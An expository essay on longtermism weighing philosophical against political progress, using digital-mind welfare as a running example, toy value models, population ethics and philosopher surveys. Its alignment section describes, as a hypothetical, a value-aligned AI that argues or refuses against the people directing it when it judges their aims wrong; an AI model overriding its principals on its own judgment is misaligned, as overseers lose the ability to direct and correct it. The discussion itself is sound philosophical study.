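# Philosophical and Political Progress: Which Limits the Long-Run Future More?

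## What would it mean for philosophy or politics to be the bottleneck?

How well the long-run future goes may depend on both philosophical and political progress. People need good enough answers to questions about what is valuable, and political arrangements that let them act on those answers. The subject belongs to longtermism, a school of thought in ethics which holds that the effects of present choices on the distant future matter a great deal. Anyone who wants to improve that future has limited time and money, and so has reason to ask whether a lack of philosophical or political progress is holding it back more.

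Philosophical progress means coming closer to correct or well-justified answers about value, rational choice and moral status (whether a being's interests count for its own sake). It counts as progress even if no one acts on the answers. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that people who doubt there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks can take "correct" to mean what they would believe about ethics after ideal reflection.

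Political capacity is the ability of a society, or of several acting together, to make collective decisions, carry them out and keep to them. This ability can serve good or bad ends, so a state that efficiently enforces a cruel law has a lot of it. The bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would most increase the value of the outcome, given the current state of the other factors. It is not necessarily the factor in the worst condition, because improving another one might increase that value more.

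### Digital minds

Suppose a society can create digital minds, software that may have experiences, and copy them by the billion. It must find out whether they can suffer. This is partly a scientific question, but no instrument measures suffering directly, so researchers also need a theory of which processes involve suffering and how much that suffering matters. The society must then hold everyone to rules that protect these minds, because a single firm or state that ignores the rules can run as many minds as its hardware allows.

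In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, since they could multiply faster than humans, live in more environments and travel more easily between stars. He has no settled view of what a good society of humans and digital beings would look like. The options range from people owning digital minds as they own software today to the minds owning themselves, earning wages and voting. The politics look no easier, because companies that profit from owning AIs have a motive to train them not to ask for rights. A country that regulated alone would mostly hurt itself, so welfare rules would probably need an international agreement that is very hard to verify.

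A mistake here could last because of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, borrows a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular moment if people had good reason before then to be unsure how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any serious probability afterwards. MacAskill likes this wording because it covers rulers who could change course but never do. For example, two governments might sign a treaty that classes digital minds as property and assign AI systems to enforce it, keeping copies of the original system to check later versions for drift. Or people might get used to owning digital minds and refuse to give them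 up.

AI is also a tool in the example, and here two senses of "alignment" differ. Intent alignment means that an AI system reliably tries to do what the people directing it want. The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out this sense in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) and called it "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). It concerns the system's motive rather than its knowledge, so an assistant that buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned in this sense if it was trying to get what the employer wanted. Christiano deliberately leaves out the problem of working out which thing is right.

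Value alignment means that an AI system reliably acts on good or correct values, whatever the people directing it want. An intent-aligned system would help a company that wanted to own suffering minds, perhaps by training the minds not to complain. A value-aligned system would argue or refuse, provided its values were right about digital suffering.

### Right or wrong, able or unable

Suppose that digital minds can suffer. A society that knows this and can act on it bans the cruel uses, inspects the data centres, and keeps inspecting them when a cheaper foreign competitor appears. If a society knows this but can't act on it, it may still seem enlightened to its own members, because its philosophers agree, its citizens are concerned, and a few careful firms comply. But the business moves to wherever the rules are lax, and more philosophical progress would do little to stop it.

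When a society reaches a wrong conclusion, a greater ability to act on it can do more harm. Suppose the society wrongly concludes that digital minds feel nothing. If it is weak, it applies the mistake unevenly. Some countries protect the minds anyway and some engineers refuse to run the worst experiments, which leaves evidence others can learn from. A strong society can make the mistake universal through a treaty that classes the minds as equipment. Manufacturers then build to that standard, and the exceptions disappear.

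A society that made the opposite error, crediting unfeeling software with feelings, might give that software resources and votes. MacAskill points out in Forethought's essay that digital beings with full political rights would soon hold almost all the voting power because there would be so many of them, and that granting AIs too many rights too early could raise the risk of losing control of them. A government too disorganised to grant such rights would be safer in that one respect.

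*Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) argues that giving actors more power does harm if their values and understanding fall below some threshold, though it does not claim to know where that threshold lies. It gives the analogy of leading a group across an island that has a lush forest and a pit of lava. Charisma, strength and food supplies help a leader who knows where the forest is, but they also help a leader who has confused the two places take everyone into the lava. The paper adds that a well-meaning but misguided actor who learns more may change course, whereas one who only gains power continues in the same harmful direction faster.

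This is a real reason to be cautious about building capacity first, and MacAskill's remark in the Forethought newsletter that some utopian movements of the twentieth century were extraordinarily harmful supports it. But weakness is still not a good goal, because a weak society also cannot repeal its mistakes or restrain its worst member, who, in the case of digital minds, might be running most of them.

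### Three ways the factors could combine

The value of improving either factor depends on how the two combine. Let P stand for philosophy and I for politics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose for illustration that P is 0.2 and I is 0.5. In the example, P could be the share of suffering digital minds that the society recognises as suffering, and I the share it can protect. The value of the outcome is then the share that it both recognises and protects.

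That share depends on the overlap between the minds the society recognises and those it can protect. If the recognised minds are also the easiest to protect, all of them fall within the half it can reach, and value is the minimum of the two numbers, 0.2. More means of protection would then add nothing, because the society knows of no other minds to protect. If recognition and protection are independent, the society protects half of the fifth it recognises, and value is the product, 0.1.

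An average fits a different case, where each factor does good without the other. Owners who recognise suffering might treat their own digital minds kindly even if no law required it, and capable institutions might prevent wars that have nothing to do with digital minds.

| How value depends on P and I | Value now | Gain from adding 0.1 to P | Gain from adding 0.1 to I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
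| Product | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If we combine P and I by taking their minimum, only philosophical progress helps until P reaches 0.5, and after that only political progress does. If we take their average, neither factor is a bottleneck. Taking their product is an intermediate case. A small gain in P is worth that gain multiplied by I, and a small gain in I is worth that gain multiplied by P, so raising the lower factor always helps more per point. Here, a small gain in P is worth 2.5 times as much as an equal gain in I.

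None of the three models can represent a powerful but mistaken society, because extra capacity never lowers the total in any of them. The product model can do so if P is allowed to be negative. Extra capacity then helps only when P is positive. For example, if P is −0.2, raising I from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the value of the outcome from −0.10 to −0.12.

For digital minds, the product of philosophical and political progress seems the most natural starting point, since recognition and protection each achieve little without the other. But it still reduces all of philosophy to one number, when the value of a future may depend on getting many moral questions right at once.

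### Why the larger shortfall may be the wrong target

A point of P and a point of I may not be equally hard to gain. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell address a closely related problem in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They treat the value of the future as the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a fraction of the best that is feasible. P and I would mostly be parts of Flourishing. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one point of Surviving. If we instead compare closing 1% of the gap to the ceiling in each factor, the ratio is 36. Switching from points to shares of the gap also raises the advantage of P over I from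 2.5 to 4.

Scale also has to be weighed alongside neglectedness, or how little effort a problem already gets, and tractability, or how far extra effort moves it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two considerations roughly cancel. They think that if their case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. Rules for digital minds, for example, are hard to establish because people may oppose welfare rights for AIs out of self-interest, and because many parties need to agree, whereas a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own.

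This kind of weighing can reverse the conclusion drawn from the product model. Suppose a given team could raise I by 0.1 in a year but P by only 0.02. Work on politics would then add 0.02 to the value of the outcome and work on philosophy 0.01, even though philosophy has by far the larger shortfall. But if thousands of officials already worked on treaties while a handful of people studied digital suffering, a newcomer might well add more through philosophy.

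MacAskill and Trammell give a reason to doubt that tractability varies without limit. Suppose each doubling of effort brings equal progress, and one doubling solves a tenth of a typical problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in effort, for the same progress. One ten times more tractable would be nearly solved after a single doubling, and few large, neglected problems can be like that. So a problem that seems tractable at all should usually fall within a range of about a hundredfold, which is still wide enough for differences in tractability to outweigh a ratio of 2.5. MacAskill and Trammell also recall that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade earlier, but became tractable once people had done the research and founded the organisations.

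Timing alone can determine which is the bottleneck. A problem that can safely wait is not today's bottleneck, however large it is, because work on it would be just as useful later. Suppose the society can hold off from making digital minds in large numbers until it understands them. Then it needs the political ability to hold off now, and it can develop the theory of suffering later, perhaps with the help of better AI researchers. (The long reflection, a proposed long period of working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, applies this idea to ethics as a whole.) If companies are instead about to create billions of minds under rules that will become permanent, a rough theory this year would be more useful than an excellent one in thirty years.

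Waiting is safe only if the society can undo what it does in the meantime. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill therefore favours AI rights laws that lapse after a fixed period, such as twenty years, unless legislators renew them. The time available may be short. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse consider a scenario in which accelerating AI progress compresses a century of technological change into a decade. This would tighten both the philosophical and political constraints, because questions that seem to belong to the far future would become urgent and would fall to institutions that already fail to keep up with digital technology.

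MacAskill and Trammell consider whether early work is still worthwhile given such an acceleration. Problems that arise late in it will get a great deal of AI labour anyway, and early work on them is more likely to prove irrelevant. They accept that the value of early work should be heavily discounted for this, but argue that its expected value can remain high even after a 90% discount. Some decisions also come early, and early work can influence how people later use AI on the rest.

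### When the outcome may already be fixed

Effort can also fail because the result was never really open. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Moorhouse wrote using a formal model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato, begins with a campaigner who gives a city bill even odds of passing in two different situations. In the first, the council members are undecided. In the second, the mayor has probably made up their mind and most members will follow, but the campaigner does not know which side the mayor is on. Lobbying looks far more promising in the first situation.

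Moorhouse applies this to flourishing, which he defines as reaching a mostly-great future, given that humanity survives. A mostly-great future achieves most of the value of the best feasible future. He imagines running many copies of present civilisation, with differences too small to notice, and asks what fraction p of the surviving copies would flourish. Nobody knows p, and it could easily be very close to 0 or 1.

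The model assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same amount α wherever p starts. It follows that the gain in probability is α × p(1 − p). This is greatest when p is one half and shrinks to almost nothing near either end. Averaging over uncertainty about p gives

expected gain = α × [m(1 − m) − variance],

where m is the average value of p and the variance measures how widely one's guesses about p spread. For a given average, then, more uncertainty always means less expected influence. Take an average of 0.1. Someone certain that p is exactly 0.1 expects a gain of 0.09α. Someone who thinks there are nine chances in ten that p is 0.01 and one in ten that it is 0.91 has the same average, and expects only about 0.017α.

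Moorhouse's guesses are less extreme than that. He puts most of the weight very close to zero, about 10% on values between 0.1 and 0.95, and a little near 1. With this spread, the expected gain from work on flourishing falls by about 60%. In Forethought's newsletter, he describes such work as "about half as promising as before". The expected gain from work on survival falls less, because people know more about survival. Nuclear near misses suggest that it was never guaranteed, and it is not hard to imagine ways humanity could survive. Work on survival now looks about twice as good, relative to work on flourishing, as it did before.

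The model compares flourishing with survival and does not divide flourishing into philosophy and politics, but its reasoning applies to any factor whose default odds are unclear. Perhaps careful people would eventually agree about digital suffering whatever anyone does now, or perhaps they never would. In either case, work on P would change it less than its average odds suggest. Politics might be just as fixed if one dominant government will decide the matter and has already made up its mind. So the argument favours neither factor until someone shows that one is more settled than the other.

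It also depends on α being unrelated to p, and Moorhouse warns that α varies enormously between problems. He finds the penalty surprisingly mild, and a factor of two is small compared with guesses about tractability that span a factor of ten or more.

The article's advice for factors that multiply is more robust, because it does not depend on the log-odds model. Forethought recommends that people working on one factor act as if they were optimistic about the others. Suppose I is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and some philosophical work would raise P by 0.1 either way. The work adds 0.09 to the value of the outcome if institutions are strong (I = 0.9) and 0.01 if they are weak (I = 0.1). Nine tenths of the expected gain comes from the world with strong institutions, so it makes sense to plan for that world even though it is no more likely.

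The advice can change which project is best. A technical test for digital suffering might raise P by 0.1, but only where a working inspectorate exists to use it, so that I is 0.9. A public campaign might raise P by 0.3, but only where I is 0.1. The campaign does more for philosophical progress on average, but the test is worth three times as much (0.045 against 0.015).

MacAskill and Trammell's argument about survival points in the opposite direction. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe matter most in worlds that were in real danger. Those worlds are probably badly run in other ways too, so the futures saved are likely to be worse than average. Similarly, good arguments about digital minds may make the most difference in societies that would otherwise have reasoned badly, and those societies may also govern badly. In the example, a gain of 0.1 in P regardless of how institutions turn out has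 an expected value of 0.05. If the average gain is the same but occurs only in the world where I is 0.1, the expected value is 0.01.

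## How much is lost if a society holds the wrong values?

The two-factor models gave philosophy a single score. How much that score matters depends on how much worse the future becomes when a capable, well-meaning society gets its values slightly wrong. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a slight error may make the future far worse. They think only a narrow range of likely futures would be mostly great, and a society could fall outside that range even if it stayed rich, free and peaceful.

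Their claim depends on how they measure value. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They place other futures on this scale by comparing them with gambles between those two outcomes. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A mostly-great future scores above 0.5, and a near-best future, which they call a eutopia, scores above 0.9.

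### Moral catastrophes, past and present

Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid ranks set by birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs for this rather than scarcity, and point out that even the victims often didn't find these arrangements obviously wrong. They think the present is no exception. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare.

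People who care little about animals may still think the world is in a moral catastrophe. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality. These groups can't all be right, but each has reason to think the world has lost much of its potential value.

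Not all of these examples are evidence of wrong values. Hardly anyone thinks children should die of preventable diseases, so those deaths mostly reflect a failure to act on values people already hold. Slavery is a better example of the danger of holding wrong values, because better institutions would not have helped much where few people saw anything wrong with it.

### A utopia that might miss most of the value

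To test whether wealth and freedom would remove such flaws, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. They then look for mistakes this society could make without noticing.

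A society could be wrong about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience matters, others think that getting what one wants matters, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today these theories mostly agree in practice, because money, health and education improve lives according to all of them. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between them. It might fill other star systems with beings in constant bliss who have no friends and learn nothing, which would be almost worthless if friendship and knowledge are essential. If only experience matters, a civilisation of scholars and artists would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

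The society could also be wrong about how much the future matters. If it discounts future value by 2% a year when it shouldn't, it will treat a good year a thousand years away as worth less than two billionths of a good year now, and may use up resources that would have done far more good later. It could also be wrong about how much of space to use. Leaving most star systems untouched is the best policy on some environmentalist views and an enormous loss on other views. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable views.

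### Five questions at 70%

Suppose the value of the future depends on five moral questions: who counts, what makes a life go well, how many people there should be, how to weigh suffering against happiness, and how to share out space. Suppose also that a society answers each well enough to keep 70% of the value. If the losses multiply, it keeps 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Correcting one answer completely raises this to 24%, and correcting three raises it to 49%. If all five answers were equally good, the society would have to keep 87% on each question to keep 50% overall.

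Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar toy model, in which each of five factors takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.03, and the best future in a thousand is worth 0.48. If 0.48 is the value of the best feasible future, the average future is worth about 6% as much, and about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much. Measured against that best feasible future, the society with five scores of 70% would achieve 35% rather than 17%. They compare such futures to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to the best.

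The model assumes the factors are independent, which makes a large difference. Suppose each answer keeps either all of the value or 40% of it, with equal probability, so the average is still 70%. With five independent answers, the expected value is 17%. But if the general quality of the society's reasoning makes all five good or all five bad, the expected value is about 51%. Real errors probably do cluster to some extent, since people who reason carefully about animals are likely to reason more carefully about digital minds too. Clustering also strengthens the case for improving reasoning in general. Raising the chance of good reasoning from 50% to 60% would add almost ten percentage points to the expected value, while the same improvement on one independent question would add about 1.4.

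Multiplication is natural for some factors. On a view that adds up everyone's wellbeing, a future with a tenth as many people, each half as well off, has a twentieth of the value. But other goods may partly replace each other. For example, extra knowledge could make up for less beauty. If the five contributions add up, a society that scores 70% on each keeps 70% of the value.

The number of questions is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one of the five into two, each scored at 70%, lowers the total from 17% to 12% even though the society is the same. And because no factor can be negative, the model can't represent a future worse than extinction, as one full of suffering could be. So the model is a good explanation of how a society can do well on average and still lose most of the value, but it is poor evidence for any particular percentage.

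### Population ethics

One question in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, could have stakes this high. Suppose a society has the resources to support either 10 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with 2 each.

| View | What determines value | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion people at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of wellbeing | 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion |
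| Critical-level, with a level of 5 | Sum of each person's wellbeing minus 5 | 950 billion | −3,000 billion |
| Average | Mean wellbeing | 100 | 2 |

On the total view, choosing the smaller population would lose half of the possible value. On the critical-level view, the larger population is worse than having no one. A third group, variable-value views, combines total and average wellbeing. Whichever population the society chose, its members could be glad to be alive, so their contentment would not show whether it had chosen correctly.

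Some philosophers deny that creating happy people makes the world better. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the independent researcher Michael St Jules defended the slogan "make people happy, not make happy people", but St Jules thinks it is bad to create miserable people. On this view, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills, and a society loses nothing by staying small.

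The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objected with an example involving four possible people. The numbers are their levels of wellbeing, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, so they seem equally good. C and D have the same people and the same total wellbeing, so a utilitarian should think D is at least as good as C. So if B is better than A, D is too. But D is just A with one more happy person, which is no improvement if creating happy people is neutral. Someone who accepts neutrality must therefore deny that B is better than A. Mogensen finds this absurd, since B replaces a life not worth living with two good ones.

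Lukas Gloor, another participant, replied that C and D have no fixed ranking. If the people already exist, their interests can decide between the two, but someone planning the population of an empty planet could defend either. St Jules was also willing to let the ranking depend on the available options. Mogensen's response is that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, and then there are no options for the ranking to depend on. The crux is whether outcomes are good or bad independently of any choice. The answer could determine whether a future with trillions of happy people is far better than an empty universe or no better.

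### Which moral views make the target narrow?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures are close to the best on that view, and "easygoing" if many are. They consider only views that rank every pair of prospects and satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which leaves out views on which some futures are incomparable.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A society that used every galaxy could still lose most of that value if a few uses of matter are far better than the rest and it chose others. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that some uses might be far better by citing a survey in which over half of respondents rated their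 most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet, but even a modest chance that some uses are enormously better makes the expected loss from ordinary uses large.

On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as good things accumulate, but such views are often still hard to satisfy. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to the good humanity adds, so the view is linear in practice. A modest civilisation can get close to the ceiling only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. Oddly, views of that kind can rank one option above another even when the second offers at least as good a chance of reaching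 every level of total value.

It also matters whether we subtract bads from goods before valuing the result or value the two separately. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which approaches a ceiling of 1, and x units of bad are worth the same amount below zero. Compare a world that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a world that has 5 units of good and no bad. If we subtract first, the mixed world is worth 0.90 and the purely good one 0.83. If we value goods and bads separately, the mixed world is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, which is less than the purely good world's 0.83.

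Adding up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each total, makes the target extremely narrow. Suppose one star system of good things gets halfway to the ceiling, and one star system of bad things gets halfway to an equally distant floor. A civilisation that fills all 10²² reachable star systems, but uses one of them for bad things, then achieves only about half of the possible value. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion is four millionths of a cent.

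Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that low-ceiling views with a joint sum are probably easygoing, but think they have serious problems. On such a view, if a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would turn the future from one no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. If suffering has no floor, such views may also imply that extinction is preferable, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a good one. These problems are real, but they are not a decisive reason to reject the easygoing view. The rival views have problems too, and MacAskill said in Tremlett's symposium that he has no positive view he is excited about.

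### Uncertainty between moral views

Someone unsure which view is right has to compare the views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill take three views with equal credence: one unbounded, one bounded above and below, and one bounded only above. They suppose that common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views, common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.53, so it counts as mostly great.

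Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this scale because it makes the weight of unbounded views depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, that discovery would have been a reason to give unbounded views less than a billionth of their previous weight, which seems absurd. They prefer either to equalise how much value varies between outcomes on each view, or to match pairs of views on judgements that both views seem to share. Both methods give unbounded views more influence, which makes the target narrow again.

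The choice of method can reverse practical conclusions. Suppose a safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction, while a risky option has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If we make the gap between extinction and the best future the same on every view, the risky option is far worse than extinction, largely because the view without a floor treats the worst future as 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If we equalise variation instead, the two options are about equally attractive. If we match pairs of views, the risky option is much better.

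Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion from this, and mention a possible objection to giving unbounded views so much weight. The objection is that someone who believes in unbounded value might care most about possible worlds with room for even more value than ours, and so should have little say about our world.

### Does value follow a power law?

Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker (tylermjohn on the Effective Altruism Forum), has a bleaker hypothesis. He suggests that moral value follows a power law across the things people like for their own sake and want to promote, weighted by how much they want them. A few of these things would then be many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest. If people go on creating what they happen to want, the future might achieve as little as 10⁻²⁰ of its potential.

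A society with the wrong values could use its resources in ways that create much less value than they could have. For example, 86 billion neurons could make one human brain or about 430 rat brains. Human brains are very unlikely to be the most valuable of all possible arrangements of matter, but people are very attached to them. The loss could be large even if utilitarianism is false. If diversity is what matters, a thousand identical worlds might be worth little more than one.

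John takes seriously the objection that our values may be definite only about familiar things. Someone might care about friendship without there being any fact about how much they value a strange new kind of computation. John also believes that at most a handful of other people share exactly his values. If value is defined this precisely, almost every future will naturally fall short of it.

The futurist Anders Sandberg thinks the hypothesis may well be true, but he disputes the gloomy interpretation in comments that John reposted. Life, consciousness and culture each brought new kinds of value, and more may follow. Sandberg estimates that if a civilisation keeps sampling new values from a power law, the best one found so far will grow roughly linearly with the number of samples. More exactly, the best of n samples typically grows like n^(1/α), where a higher α means that extreme values are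 rarer. Growth is linear if α is 1 and follows the square root of n if α is 2.

This is a good reason to expect improvement while the search continues, but lock-in could end the search early. The argument also does not fully answer John, who worries about both what people will find and what they will want. They might discover the most valuable thing in the universe but not want to create much of it.

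### The case that a good society is already near the top

Many people will find this perverse, and MacAskill made their case himself in the symposium, using a version of common-sense utopia that stays within the solar system and lasts about five billion years. On a linear view, it would be better to give up that utopia for a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society around every reachable star, with extinction otherwise. He considers this the most problematic implication of classical utilitarianism. The problem doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since it also seems wrong to give up common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If intuitions like these are why we believe in a ceiling on value, MacAskill thinks the solar-system utopia is probably more than halfway to that ceiling.

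There are other reasons to think that a good society could be close to the best possible. Gloor pointed out that many people's life goals don't need vast resources, and that common-sense utopia would secure a future for them and the people they love. Another participant, David Manheim, suggested that nearly identical lives may add little value, so a limited number of people could achieve most of what is possible. If so, most of the remaining gap would come from war, poverty and tyranny, which most people already agree are bad. In the product model, if philosophy is at 0.9 and politics at 0.3, a small gain in politics adds three times as much value as an equal gain in philosophy.

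Moorhouse accepted in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that some views of this kind are coherent, such as wanting only that one's own part of the universe goes well and that the rest avoids anything morally repugnant. A reader asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that humanity will probably miss, instead of making society steadily better. Moorhouse replied that he hopes the two aims recommend similar actions, since concentrated power, for instance, looks bad for both. The reader then cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

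But even common-sense utopia depends on some philosophical answers. It includes very little suffering among animals and digital beings, and a society can't achieve that without knowing which beings suffer. An easygoing person can ignore how best to use a galaxy, but still needs to know which beings matter morally and what harms them.

In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), William_S similarly asked whether it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, even if an optimal future required complete answers. Dai thought there was a significant chance of being lucky in this way. For example, influencing larger or richer universes might be impossible or not worthwhile, in which case we would lose nothing by never working out how to do it. But Dai did not want people trying to reduce existential risk to rely on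 luck.

William_S then explained that a pretty good future could mean human descendants living happy lives, even if they missed much larger opportunities. William_S agreed that neglecting philosophy risked losing a lot of value, but not that a pretty good future required enormous philosophical progress. So William_S and Dai disagreed partly about how good a "pretty good" future has to be. But Dai also worried that AI systems could corrupt people's values, which could spoil even a modest future, and saw few ways to prevent this without much more philosophical progress.

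### MacAskill's estimates

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments he later published with Moorhouse moved his estimate closer to 10%, and deeper analysis then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These are one philosopher's judgements, and a roughly tenfold revision suggests that the evidence constrains them only loosely.

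The estimates are averages over possible futures. An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a worthless future otherwise, or a guaranteed future worth 7% as much as the best. Wrong values are only one possible reason for a low figure, because a society that knows what is best but fails to bring it about also lowers the average. The estimates also include the possibility that people will deliberately look for the best future or reach it through trade. The narrow-target argument leaves this out, since it concerns how often futures would be mostly great if nobody tried harder to promote the best outcome than people do today.

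Futures worse than extinction would lower the average further. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks whether humanity's survival is desirable, and notes that our treatment of animals suggests we may also mistreat artificial minds that we see mainly as tools. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly set such futures aside and focus on making good ones better. Moorhouse adds that a low-scoring future need not be bleak, because one that achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible could still contain far more joy and freedom than all of history so far.

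## Does philosophy converge on answers?

If only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, people will probably have to aim for those futures deliberately, and they can do so together only if they roughly agree on which ones they are. Professional philosophers have spent longer on such questions than almost anyone, so their opinions are a good first test of whether reflection leads to agreement.

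### What philosophers believe

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) compare two surveys they ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. In 2009 they put 30 questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, and 931 (about 47%) replied. Other people could also take the survey, which brought the total to 3,226 respondents. In 2020 they expanded the list to 100 questions and wrote to 7,685 philosophers, made up of permanent and tenure-track staff in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Only 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Correcting for gender and specialism changes few results by more than three points, but nobody can correct for unknown differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

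In 2020, 62% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants, while 26% favoured antirealism, which denies this. They split three ways on the main theories of how to act: 37% endorsed virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% endorsed deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31% endorsed consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. These figures include people who endorsed more than one theory. No theory was the sole choice of more than 25%.

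Philosophers sometimes agree much more on practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first trimester was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. So philosophers can agree about what to do even when they disagree about why. But they tend to share a political outlook (53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism), which may explain some of this agreement better than argument does.

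Bourget and Chalmers measured how opinion had changed by comparing the 2009 results with those from a similar group of 100 departments in 2020, which had a 27% response rate. The table counts only people who chose a single answer.

| Position | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral antirealism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
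| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Normative ethics: any other response | 32.3% | 38.0% |

Realism gained a little support, but no theory of how to act gained any. The rise in other responses may partly reflect the new survey form, which made it easier to endorse several views. Among people who answered both surveys, support for consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%, but most views gained or lost less than two points relative to their rivals. These are net changes, so two philosophers who swapped positions would cancel out.

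The 2020 survey also gives a reason to doubt that philosophers' judgements are reliable. In one question, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among philosophers who took a side on the first question, 78% favoured diverting the trolley when the two questions came in one order, and 89% when they came in the other.

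### Why arguments settle so little

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, takes it as obvious that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. His central claim is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions, such as whether we have free will or what the basic principles of morality are. "Large" means as much convergence as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He would measure convergence by taking the questions that philosophers considered big at the start of a period and seeing how much agreement on the eventual leading answer had grown by the end. Starting from today's big questions would be unfair, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big.

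No one surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers has to rely on partial evidence. On 23 of the 30 questions in the 2009 survey, the leading view had less than 60% support. He also compares the 23 problems David Hilbert posed for mathematics in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven, but philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

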